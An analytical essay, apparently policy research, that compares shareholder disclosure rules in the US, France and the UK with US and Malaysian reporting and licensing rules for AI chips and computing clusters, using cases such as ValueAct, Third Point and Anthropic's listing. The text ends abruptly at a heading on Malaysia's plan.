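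Nvidia invests in companies that buy or rent its chips. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Under the same deal, Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. Nvidia bought another $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's listing, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. At $83 a share, the second purchase equals about 0.9% of the company.

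A stake like that is far below every percentage threshold in this area, and Nvidia could hold similar stakes in dozens of customers without filing a Schedule 13G for any of them. Nvidia's influence comes from deciding who gets scarce chips, and it would have that influence even if it owned no shares. Share disclosure is therefore the wrong tool for Nvidia, and a record of which customers it has invested in and how many chips it supplies to each would be more useful.

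MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. US foreign-investment rules apply to these funds, and whether a stake counts as passive depends more on the rights attached to it than on its size. A fund that receives only financial reports is probably passive, but a fund with an observer's seat or access to technical information is not, even if it holds only 1%.

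A fund in which a foreign government owns at least 49% must notify CFIUS before taking 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive US business. A large non-voting stake would not trigger this requirement. In its March 2026 request, the FTC asked whether merger filings reveal enough about sovereign funds and the governments behind them, and whether filers should also report their compliance with the CFIUS rules. Such reporting would help merger and CFIUS officials compare what an investor has told each of them.

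In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Intel described the stake as passive because the government would have no board seat and no special rights to information. The government can vote its shares, but it promised to follow the recommendations of Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received warrants for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

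No agency had to decide whether the government's stake in Intel was passive, because the US share-reporting law does not apply to the federal government and the merger law exempts transfers to federal agencies. A private investor in the same position would have found the label hard to defend. President Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign about two weeks before the deal, and the government also sets Intel's export rules and pays it subsidies. The warrants give Intel a financial reason to keep its factories, and whether to keep them is surely a basic business decision. The government's promise to vote with the board limits what it can do as a shareholder, but most of its power over Intel does not come from owning shares.

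### What Anthropic's early holders must report

Anthropic's listing shows how much a company's share structure can affect disclosure. Schedules 13D and 13G now apply to its Class A shares, which the public can buy and have one vote each. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. These become Class A shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

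Non-voting shares do not count towards the 5% threshold, and neither company can gain votes by converting its Class N shares. Amazon and Google therefore appear to have no duty to file either schedule for these shares, though together they own 28% of Anthropic. The public learned their percentages from the prospectus but may not get regular updates, because the yearly table of large holders that US companies must publish covers only voting shares.

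Amazon also has unconverted notes, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon can convert them only while it owns 12% or less of Anthropic, and that it chose not to waive that cap for the listing. Amazon already owns 14.6% of the outstanding shares, so the contract may use a different measure of ownership. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, including shares promised to employees, and Amazon's 1.94 billion would be 10.7% of those. Google has a similar cap of 14.99%.

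If Amazon's notes converted into voting shares, the cap would probably not exempt them from reporting on Schedule 13D or 13G, because the prospectus wording suggests that Amazon could have waived it. But Amazon converted other notes into Class N shares, and if the rest convert into the same class, Amazon would not have to report them on either schedule because Class N shares carry no votes.

Early investors who already held more than 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares when the company registered the class must file Schedule 13G within 45 days of the end of the year. The deadline is 16 February 2027, allowing for a weekend and a public holiday. These holders are exempt investors, so they do not have to certify their purpose.

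There may be very few of them. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares in a slightly earlier version of the prospectus were 14.7% of Anthropic and 33.9% of Class N, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. This gives a rough size for Class A:

1.92 billion ÷ 0.147 ≈ 13.1 billion shares in total

1.92 billion ÷ 0.339 ≈ 5.7 billion Class N shares

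13.1 billion − 5.7 billion ≈ 7.4 billion Class A shares

The threshold is 5% of 7.4 billion shares, or about 370 million, worth some $31 billion at the listing price. The prospectus named only Amazon and Alphabet as significant outside holders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Venture funds and sovereign investors such as Singapore's GIC may have billions of dollars in the company and never file.

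Even the founders might not have to report their holdings. Each of the seven had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares in September 2026, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 3.3% of the class each. Together they have roughly 1.7 billion shares, or 23%, and would have to report if they counted as a group. They act together through a company that owns a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But an agreement about how to vote that share may not make them a group for their Class A shares. If they are a group, they can use Schedule 13G as exempt investors, even though together they control most shareholder votes.

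The rules apply differently to someone who buys shares after the listing. Amazon must keep its shares for six months to a year. If it then sold a fifth of them to one fund, the sold shares would become Class A shares and the fund would own about 5% of that class. If that took the fund past the threshold, it would have to file Schedule 13D, which requires it to explain its purpose, or qualify for the short form as a passive investor or institution. Amazon never had to explain its purpose under the same rules, although its stake was five times as large.

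## How can a regulator test a shareholder's stated intention?

A regulator can look for conduct that contradicts the shareholder's statement, or read the shareholder's private documents. It can also hold the shareholder to the statement for a fixed period, which makes sincerity matter less. US antitrust officials have relied on conduct and documents, while France and the UK also make some statements binding. These rules apply to company shares but not to chips.

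### Why intention is hard to prove

Suppose Calder owns 7% of Northmere and has certified that it is passive. If Calder's managers want to replace Northmere's board, they may be the only people who know. Calder's intention can also change without it buying or selling any shares.

A conditional intention is harder still to test. Calder might plan to stay passive unless Northmere's share price falls below $15, and then to bid for the company. When it signs, Calder has no immediate plan to act, but it has already chosen a target, a price and a course of action, which is far more than most passive holders have done.

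US antitrust officials have long refused to treat an investor as passive if it is seriously considering a takeover, even if it has made no final decision. The FTC (2015) quotes a 1988 speech in which one of its officials, James Mullenix, said that such a company is not buying solely for investment. It is hard to decide which conditional plans should disqualify an investor. Almost any shareholder would turn against managers who committed fraud, so a rule against every conditional plan would leave almost nobody passive.

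### Conduct

Ohlhausen and Wright (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Maureen K. Ohlhausen and Joshua D. Wright*, reproduce the FTC's full 1978 list of acts that could be inconsistent with the investment exemption from merger notification:

- nominating a candidate for the company's board;
- proposing corporate action that needs shareholders' approval;
- soliciting proxies, which means asking other shareholders for authority to cast their votes;
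- having a controlling shareholder, director, officer or employee who is also a director or officer of the company;
- competing with the company;
- doing any of these things in relation to a business that controls the company.

An investor that merely votes its shares can still qualify for the exemption. Officials can check most of the acts on the list without asking what the investor wanted, and most acts have a date, which helps to show when an investor changed its mind. But the acts often come too late to be useful, because an investor can finish buying before it nominates anyone. The list also misses conditional plans. For example, Calder would do nothing on the list while it waited for the price to reach $15.

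The Third Point case shows how much a holder can do before the first listed act. Three funds run by Third Point, a New York investment firm, bought Yahoo shares between 8 August and 8 September 2011. Each fund passed the notification threshold, then $66 million, but relied on the exemption and did not notify the agencies until 16 September. According to the complaint, from 10 August the firm was asking people whether they would like to be Yahoo's chief executive or join its board. It also allegedly assembled a rival list of directors, drafted a letter to Yahoo, discussed a fight for shareholders' votes, and said publicly that it was prepared to propose its own candidates, which was the only one of these steps that outsiders could have seen.

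Third Point paid no fine because, the FTC explained, the funds had filed fairly soon and this was their first violation. *Third Point settles with U.S. over 2011 Yahoo disclosures* reports that the firm instead accepted a five-year agreement. The agreement barred it from using the exemption if it had done anything on the 1978 list, or had approached possible directors and not abandoned the effort. Because abandoned approaches to directors don't count, an investor that has truly changed its mind can become passive again.

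The FTC also warned that the test is still the investor's intention. Clear evidence of a plan can defeat the exemption even if the investor has not acted on it, and no single act is likely to be decisive. Investors therefore cannot evade the rule just by avoiding the listed acts, but an honest investor who avoids them still cannot be sure of the exemption.

### Private papers

The best evidence of an investor's intention is usually something the investor wrote before any investigation began. The leading example is ValueAct, a San Francisco investment firm that bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes after these two rival oilfield-services companies announced a merger in November 2014. ValueAct did not notify the antitrust agencies of its purchases.

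The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. VA Partners I, LLC* (2016), quotes ValueAct's internal papers at length. On 5 December 2014, the day ValueAct's main fund passed the notification threshold for Halliburton, a partner asked whether the firm could get a new executive pay plan adopted there without a board seat. ValueAct's chief executive liked the idea, and eleven days later he wrote that owning both Halliburton and Baker Hughes would let the firm "drive new terms to get the deal done" if problems arose. Another email discussed selling parts of Baker Hughes if the merger failed, and a draft memo said that ValueAct would then probably take a more active role in overseeing the company.

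ValueAct toned down the memos before sending them to investors in January 2015, but they still said its stakes would make the merger more likely. It also advertised its influence to potential investors with a slide headed "our activism scorecard", which showed 41 board seats and 33 changes of chief executive or finance chief across 79 core investments.

These papers dealt with all three difficulties. They recorded private plans, and their dates made it hard to argue that ValueAct had been passive when it bought the shares and only later changed its mind. They also set out what the firm would do if the merger ran into trouble.

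The case would have been weaker if it had rested on conduct alone. ValueAct held more than fifteen meetings or calls with senior managers, but the complaint does not allege that it nominated a director or solicited proxies. The most troubling allegation concerns an act that is not on the 1978 list. ValueAct allegedly told Halliburton's chief executive that it was willing to pressure the head of Baker Hughes, a competitor, over how he would run Baker Hughes if the merger failed.

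In July 2016 ValueAct agreed to pay $11 million, nearly twice the previous record of $5.67 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Obtains Record Fine and Injunctive Relief against Activist Investor*. The complaint had asked for at least $19 million. That was close to the legal maximum, which was then $16,000 a day for each violation. Up to the date of the complaint, the three alleged violations had lasted 419, 319 and 491 days:

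(419 + 319 + 491) × $16,000 ≈ $19.7 million

The department justified a large penalty partly by citing six earlier violations by ValueAct funds. ValueAct said it fundamentally disagreed with the government's reading of the facts, according to Institutional Investor's *The Morning Brief*. It said it had settled because the maximum penalty was about to rise by 150%. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the papers proved the government's claims.

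The settlement provides a useful test for conditional plans. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *United States v. VA Partners I, LLC* (2016), ValueAct cannot use the exemption if its investment strategy "identifies circumstances in which" it may take certain steps, including proposing a merger or sale, changing the terms of one, and proposing changes to the company's prices or output. This test would disqualify a shareholder with Calder's $15 plan, but not one who would simply react to a fraud.

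Papers have two weaknesses as evidence. First, an investor may write little down. ValueAct had to explain its strategy to its partners and investors, but a rich individual who invests alone does not, and other firms can learn from the case to write less. Second, a regulator needs grounds and legal powers to demand the papers. The settlement lets the department inspect ValueAct's records and interview its staff, but it does not cover other investors. A modest improvement would be to require any investor that claims to be passive to keep any written reasons it has for buying, so that they still exist if an investigation begins.

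### Declarations that bind the holder

France requires large shareholders to declare their plans for the next six months. The duty applies when a holder passes 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the shares or votes of a French company listed on a regulated market. French Business Law's *Article L233-7 of the French Commercial code* requires the holder to explain how it paid for the shares and whether it is acting with others. The holder must also state whether it will keep buying, whether it wants control or a board seat, and what strategy it has for the company. *Article 223-17* (2012), a rule of the AMF, the French markets regulator, adds details such as plans to merge the company, change its business or delist its shares.

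Under French law, a holder may change its intention within the six months, but it must then publish a new declaration, with reasons, without delay. The new declaration starts another six-month period.

France also has a lighter tier for firms that manage portfolios for clients. Such a firm can make a short standard declaration when it passes 10% or 15% in the ordinary course of business. It must state that it does not plan to seek control or a board seat, and must operate independently of any other business.

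The French system deals only partly with conditional plans. Calder should probably disclose its $15 plan as part of its strategy, but a vague declaration that its purchases will depend on market conditions would be hard to contradict later. With 7% of the company, Calder would have to report the size of its stake but not its plans.

A regulator can punish a late declaration more easily than an insincere one. During the US company XPO's 2015 takeover of the French logistics company Norbert Dentressangle, the hedge fund Elliott had to declare whether it would sell its shares to the bidder. Freshfields' *The French market regulator is paying attention to activism* reports that Elliott announced on 10 July, nearly a month late, that it would not sell, and that it was fined €20 million. The enforcement committee of the AMF, the French market regulator, found that the delay and some inaccurate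 reports were meant to hide Elliott's plan to stop XPO from forcing the remaining shareholders to sell, and so negotiate a higher price. The two Elliott firms appealed. In 2021, the AMF fined the investor Consellior €80,000, partly for declaring late that it had changed its mind about selling its shares to a bidder.

The UK Takeover Code makes one kind of statement more strictly binding. Under Rule 2.8, an investor that says it does not intend to bid for a company may not do so for six months, and nor may anyone acting with it. The ban covers announcing even a possible offer, as LexisNexis' *Statement of intention not to make an offer* explains. The Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, can agree to lift the restrictions. Otherwise the investor can escape them only in circumstances that it reserved in its statement. The Takeover Panel's *Note to Advisers in Relation to Rule 2.8 Statements*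 (2022) gives the standard ones:

- the target company's board agrees;
- someone else announces a firm intention to bid;
- the target announces a reverse takeover, or a plan to let someone gain a large stake without the bid that the Code would normally require;
- the Panel decides that circumstances have changed materially.

If another bidder has already announced a firm offer, the board's agreement counts only after that offer has lapsed or the bidder has withdrawn it. When the company is not the subject of a bid or possible bid, the investor can add other exceptions if the Panel consents. The Panel can also excuse a possible bidder from announcing its interest. According to the Takeover Panel's *Practice Statement 28* (2023), that bidder faces the same six months of restrictions, with additional restrictions for the first three months.

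The Panel has to decide only whether the investor made a bid, not whether its statement was sincere. A change of mind does not excuse a bid, and the investor must publish its conditions in advance. A fall in the share price is not a standard exception, so the statement would probably block Calder's $15 plan for six months. This is the most reliable of these tests but also the narrowest, because the statement does not stop an investor from voting or campaigning for new directors, and ordinary shareholders never have to make it.

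### Loss of votes and standstill agreements

Under French Business Law's *Article L233-14 of the French Commercial code*, a shareholder in a French company who fails to make a required declaration automatically loses the votes on its shares above the level it should have declared, until two years after it corrects the omission. Suppose Calder went from 4% to 9% of a French company without reporting that it had passed 5%. If it corrected its report in March 2027, it would lose the votes on the 4% above that threshold until March 2029.

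This penalty does not depend on why the holder failed to report. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld it in *Cons. const., 28 févr. 2014, n° 2013-369 QPC*.

A commercial court can go further and suspend any or all of a shareholder's votes for up to five years if the shareholder made no declaration or departed from its declared plans within the six months. The company's chair, another shareholder or the AMF can ask for the suspension. But courts generally refuse unless they find an intention to conceal, according to Soulier Avocats' *The suspension of voting rights in listed companies is not unconstitutional*. The regulator may therefore still have to prove the shareholder's intent.

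Losing votes for two years is a much heavier sanction than the brief US bar on voting after a change of intention. It works well against holders who want influence, because it takes away what they were trying to gain. It matters less to someone who broke the rules to buy shares cheaply, since the shares keep their value.

A standstill agreement is a contract that limits a holder before anything has gone wrong. The investor promises the company not to take certain steps for a set period, such as buying more shares, nominating directors or bidding for the company. The company may offer a board seat or confidential information in return. A standstill can directly address a conditional plan, because Calder could promise not to bid at any price. It also replaces a question about Calder's intentions with one about whether Calder kept its contract.

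The company's managers negotiate a standstill contract and can often waive it. They may care more about protecting their jobs than about whether other shareholders know what Calder wants. The test that SEC staff use for ownership caps would also work well here, although they have not applied it to standstills. A regulator should give little weight to a standstill that the company can waive.

### How large must a penalty be?

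A holder who cares only about money will break a rule if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of detection × penalty

The SEC alleged that Elon Musk saved $150 million by reporting his Twitter stake late, and his trust agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. If the allegation is right, the penalty was 1% of the amount saved, which would not have deterred someone who considered only the money, even if they were certain to be caught.

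| Probability of detection | Expected cost of a $1.5 million penalty | Penalty needed to cancel a $150 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $750,000 | $300 million |
| 10% | $150,000 | $1.5 billion |

The penalties in the last column include any order to repay the gain. If a court made the holder repay $150 million, the additional fine needed would be zero at a 100% chance of detection, $150 million at 50%, and $1.35 billion at 10%.

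Which row applies depends on the offence. Late reports are easy to detect once the holder files, because anyone with the trading records can work out when the report was due, so the top row is roughly right for the Twitter case. False statements of purpose are much harder to detect. The bottom row may be closer for them, though nobody knows the true detection rate. The gain would also differ, because the $150 million estimate is for one unusually large purchase.

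Legal costs, private lawsuits and damage to an investor's reputation add to the deterrent, particularly if the investor needs to raise money from others. But in the Twitter example, these would have to cost the holder another $148.5 million to cancel the alleged gain, even if detection were certain. Private suits can also fail, as when Sears shareholders sued ESL and lost. The Department of Justice notes that private parties cannot bring an antitrust suit over a failure to notify the antitrust agencies.

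Daily penalties are also flawed because they depend on how long a violation lasts, not on how much the holder gained. At $40,000 a day, the antitrust maximum from August 2016, a single violation would have to last more than ten years to cost the holder $150 million.

Courts are unlikely to impose $1.5 billion penalties for paperwork offences, and a fine that large attached to a vague test would frighten honest investors. Improving detection is more promising, because raising its probability from 10% to 50% cuts the penalty needed for deterrence by four-fifths.

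### Rules that ignore intention

A regulator could avoid these problems by looking only at the size of a stake. Ohlhausen and Wright proposed exempting all stakes of up to 10% from merger notification, and MFA requested the same exemption in 2026. Both commissioners dissented when the FTC voted 3–2 to act against Third Point. They thought the funds' Yahoo stake posed no threat to competition, and they worried that the existing test would discourage shareholders from pressing badly run companies to improve. Between 1979 and 2011, the agencies asked for more information about only 3.31% of all notified deals. In 1988 the agencies said their available records showed no challenge to a purchase of 10% or less.

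Ohlhausen and Wright suggested the less drastic change of denying the exemption only to investors that had done something on the 1978 list. This would make the rule more predictable, but it would let investors buy shares under the exemption and do those things later.

The FTC majority replied in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that most notified deals are harmless, so the agencies could not enforce the notification rules if they had to show harm each time. The majority added that Third Point could still campaign at Yahoo as long as it notified the agencies and waited.

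ValueAct's case, a year later, is a problem for the dissenters. The government objected to the firm's purpose, not the size of its stakes, so a flat 10% exemption would have covered both stakes. Ohlhausen and Wright could answer that the government stopped the merger anyway by suing the two companies. Still, a shareholder with large stakes in two rivals deserves more attention than one with a stake in a single company, and officials can check for this without asking about intention. If a flat exemption excludes competitors and major business partners, it should therefore also exclude investors with a large stake in one of the company's rivals. MGX, which has invested in several competing AI developers, might then have to notify the agencies of a voting stake even if it was entirely passive.

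For public share reports, a rule based on size alone would mean abolishing the short form and requiring everyone above 5% to file the long one. On the 2022 figures, investors would then file about eight times as many initial long forms. The SEC's 1998 estimates put the extra work at 4.75 hours a form:

8,433 × 4.75 ≈ 40,000 hours a year

That is roughly the work of twenty full-time employees across the whole market, so paperwork is a weak objection. The stronger objection, which was the argument behind the 1998 rule, is that irrelevant reports would make the few that matter hard to find. Harmless holders would also have to reveal their funding and recent trades. A better compromise would keep the short form but add a few facts that do not depend on intention, such as whether the holder also has swaps or warrants on the company's shares.

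A regulator could also base the lighter tier on rights, by requiring investors to give up the power to nominate directors or campaign for votes for as long as they use the short form. This would suit a fund that never expects to use those powers, and officials could confirm that an investor had given them up by reading a contract. But it would penalise a holder who is content today and wants to be able to object if the company's managers fail. If investors also had to give up their votes, the large block of shares held by index managers would go unvoted, which would strengthen the company's managers and any remaining large shareholder.

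## What must holders of AI chips and computing clusters disclose?

No US law in force makes everyone with a large number of AI chips report them. The federal government proposed such a rule in 2024 but never finalised it. The main US rule today took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence when data centres outside the US supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The government learns about some holdings through this rule, but the rule does not create a general register of chip owners. Malaysia plans to make data centres declare the chips they import.

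| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a duty | Does the holder's purpose change the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal on computing clusters (2024) | Never took effect | A cluster above 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 300 Gbit/s | No |
| US rule on remote access (2026) | In force | More than 12 million TPP of computing for companies from restricted countries | Yes, if only recommender systems use the computing |
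| US licence rule for five countries (2026) | In force | Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No, but the location of the recipient's headquarters does |
| Malaysian disclosure plan (2026) | Bill expected in 2027 | Chips subject to US export controls | No, on the terms announced so far |
| EU, California and New York AI laws | Enacted | Training a model with more than 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (both states) | The reason for holding chips is irrelevant |

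### The cluster report that never took effect

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the closest the US has come to a large-holder report for compute. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. The holder would have to disclose the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

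The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published a draft regulation in September 2024. The draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), counted a cluster as large if its theoretical maximum speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second for AI training and its machines shared networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

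To convert the speed test into H100 chips, divide an H100's TPP by 16. This gives its speed on 16-bit numbers, which developers commonly use for training:

15,832 ÷ 16 = 989.5 trillion operations per second

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

The draft did not specify the bit length of the numbers used to measure computing speed. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. At the 8-bit speed, about 50,500 chips would meet the threshold, so a holder with 70,000 could have argued that it was either above or below the threshold.

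The networking test could also exempt a very large holding from reporting. A company with three separate sites of 60,000 H100s each would own 180,000 chips but, measured at 16-bit speed, have no cluster to report. That makes sense if the aim is to find machines that can train one enormous model together, but it would leave a strange gap in a register of ownership.

The draft would have required holders to notify BIS every quarter of anything they planned to do in the next six months. Suppose it had become law and Northmere had decided in February 2025 to expand its cluster from 40,000 H100s to 110,000 by September. Northmere would have had to tell BIS by 15 April, months before it had the extra chips. A buyer of shares, by contrast, reports only after passing 5%.

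The first notice would have been a short email. BIS would then have sent questions, which the holder would have had 30 days to answer. The topics the draft required BIS to ask about all concerned AI models and national security risks, such as who owned a model and how its developer had tested it. BIS could have added other questions, and would have needed to, because the order also required reports of the location and power of each cluster. A landlord like Northmere, which trains no models, would have had little to say on most of the listed topics.

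The draft was also weak at tracking holders who stopped building. It required notices from anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, which does not clearly cover someone who simply keeps one. Such a holder could apparently confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, then stop reporting while still running all its chips.

A landlord, a bank and an AI developer with identical clusters would have had to send the same notice, whatever their purpose in holding them. Intent would have mattered only because a plan to build a cluster was enough to trigger a report. Such a plan is easier to prove than a plan to take over a company, since the builder has to order chips and arrange a power supply well in advance.

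The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024, and it promised to keep their answers confidential. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024) presents the reports as a way to understand the most advanced AI systems and help the defence industry prepare for them. BIS had no reason to publish anything, because it was not trying to warn a market about changes in ownership.

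President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the regulation, and no final version appears to have followed. The government got some information from a compulsory survey BIS issued in January 2024, but the survey went to companies identified as developing powerful models or planning to, so BIS may never have asked owners who only rented out their chips. Its power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, a law on defence supplies. While that Act remains in force, a later president could probably revive the reports without a new statute.

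### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. For several years those companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). As an interim final rule, it is already in force while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

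The rule applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that these items are going to a data centre outside the US that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or will do so. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. For H100s, the threshold works out as:

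12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This result is the same at 8-bit and 16-bit precision, because TPP already accounts for bit length. National Law Review estimates that four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system exceed the threshold.

A restricted company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary elsewhere, because BIS looks at the headquarters of the ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers an independent customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Suppliers must therefore ask data centres who owns and controls their customers.

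Splitting the chips between buildings does not help if the sites are "linked data centres", meaning that they share resources and workloads as one system. Suppose Northmere opens sites in Frankfurt and Dublin and rents a Chinese company 700 H100s in the first and 100 in the second:

700 × 15,832 ≈ 11.1 million TPP

800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP

The Frankfurt site alone is below the threshold, but the two sites together exceed it if they are linked. The links can be digital as well as physical, so this test is much broader than the 300-gigabit test in the 2024 draft.

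The threshold appears to count the rated power available to a customer, not how long the customer uses it. If so, a restricted company that rents 5,000 H100s for an hour a month is above the limit, while one that rents 750 all year is below it, even though the second gets about 110 times as much computing. Counting chip-hours would measure work done better, but suppliers could not calculate the total in advance.

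BIS also says that a separate control has applied to some rentals since 2023, requiring a supplier to have a licence if a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing. A Chinese company that rents 300 chips in a 500-chip data centre is far below 12 million TPP but above that 50% limit. BIS has invited companies that broke the 2023 control, as it now reads it, to come forward.

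The legal basis for the new rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court might therefore accept controls on shipping the chips but reject controls on renting out their computing power.

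None of this requires holders to disclose large holdings. A company with 100,000 H100s in Norway and no restricted customers does not need a licence under this control and does not have to tell BIS what it owns. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the US, even if they rent chips to a Chinese company. It is designed to control certain customers' access to chips, and anything BIS learns about ownership is incidental.

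### Why one threshold is 133 times the other

At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP, about 133 times the threshold in the 2026 rule. The two thresholds are so far apart because the 2024 draft was meant to find the few organisations able to train the largest models. It also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a single training run, and a cluster exactly at its speed threshold could complete such a run in:

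10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

In practice the run would take longer, because no cluster works at full speed the whole time. With 12 million TPP, the same run would take more than four years even at full speed.

The 2026 rule is meant to limit what restricted companies can do, and they can do a great deal with a cluster below the 2024 threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have the same rated computing speed as H100s. That is roughly 32 million TPP, nearly three times the 2026 threshold but only 2% of the 2024 one, so a threshold as high as the 2024 one would miss rentals of that size.

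If a threshold as low as 758 H100s applied to everyone, many ordinary cloud customers, universities and companies would presumably have to report, and officials would have to search their reports for the few that mattered. The 2026 rule avoids most of this by applying only to restricted customers.

Fixed thresholds also catch more holders as chips improve. By National Law Review's figures, Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, or 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. It would have taken about 44,000 B200s to reach the 2024 threshold, compared with 101,000 H100s. BIS planned to update its thresholds to account for such improvements. A 5% threshold for shares does not need similar updates.

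### When a declared use changes the duty

The 2026 rule has one exclusion based on use, which requires no licence for computing that a restricted company uses only for commercial recommender systems. These systems rank or suggest products and posts on shopping sites and social media. The supplier must still file a report with BIS covering the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

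The exclusion for recommender companies is the closest thing in current law to a passive tier for compute. Like a passive shareholder, a recommender company gets a lighter duty by declaring that it will not do what the regulator fears. But a passive shareholder disclaims control of a company, while a recommender company fully controls the chips it rents and only promises to limit them to one kind of work. It must use them for nothing else. A shopping company that also uses the chips to write product descriptions loses the exclusion, because the definition leaves out any system that generates new content.

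Suppliers cannot yet be sure how long the exclusion will last. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict its text, because the introduction says data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and must then get a licence. BIS should correct this before February, when the 90 days end.

An earlier US rule would have combined a declaration of use with a size threshold. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have let companies from certain allied countries receive advanced chips in those countries without a licence if they signed a certificate. Among other things, the buyer had to promise not to use the chips, without permission, to train certain powerful models for companies from outside that group. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a cumulative total of 253 million TPP:

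253,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 16,000 H100s

That certificate resembled the passive certification for shares, but it contained specific promises about future conduct. A regulator would find it easier to show that a buyer had broken such a promise than that a shareholder had secretly wanted control. But BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### When the use changes after delivery

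A chip can be sold for a permitted use and start serving a restricted company a year later. BIS treats that change as a new transfer under the 2026 rule, even if the chip stays in place. Whoever owns or operates the hardware must get authorisation for the transfer, including a company that had no part in importing the hardware. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty.

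Suppose Northmere rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a German software company, and a Chinese group then buys that company. Although the chips, contract and work are unchanged, the customer's ultimate parent is now in China and the customer has access to 15.8 million TPP, so Northmere would appear to need authorisation to continue. Northmere may not hear about the takeover immediately, which is a good reason for its contracts to require customers to report changes of ownership.

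Share law is less strict about a change of purpose than the rules for data-centre operators, who need permission from BIS and may be refused. Calder can decide to seek control of Northmere without anyone's permission, but it must then file the long form and cannot vote or buy shares for a short time.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS applies this deadline to data centres that provide "significant" computing power but, as WilmerHale notes, does not define the word. It probably means more than 12 million TPP.

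### Monthly reports on chips sent to five countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them to restricted users. Sending them to the United Arab Emirates also requires a licence, with an exception for approved companies and government bodies.

In the five countries, the recipient's purpose makes no difference, but its nationality does. No licence is necessary if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US, provided that the supplier reports the delivery. The supplier files the report, not the recipient, and must do so by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review (2026) lists the contents:

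- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the destination and any additional end users;
- the product, its export classification and its TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

These reports are the closest thing in force to a chip register, and they trace ownership further than a Schedule 13G does. But they record deliveries rather than holdings. If Ostrin receives 2,000 chips in Malaysia in January and 3,000 in June, BIS can add the two reports, but the total will not match Ostrin's holdings there if it already had chips in the country before November 2026 or has since scrapped some. BIS also gets no monthly report about Ostrin's chips in Japan or Texas.

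### Malaysia's plan

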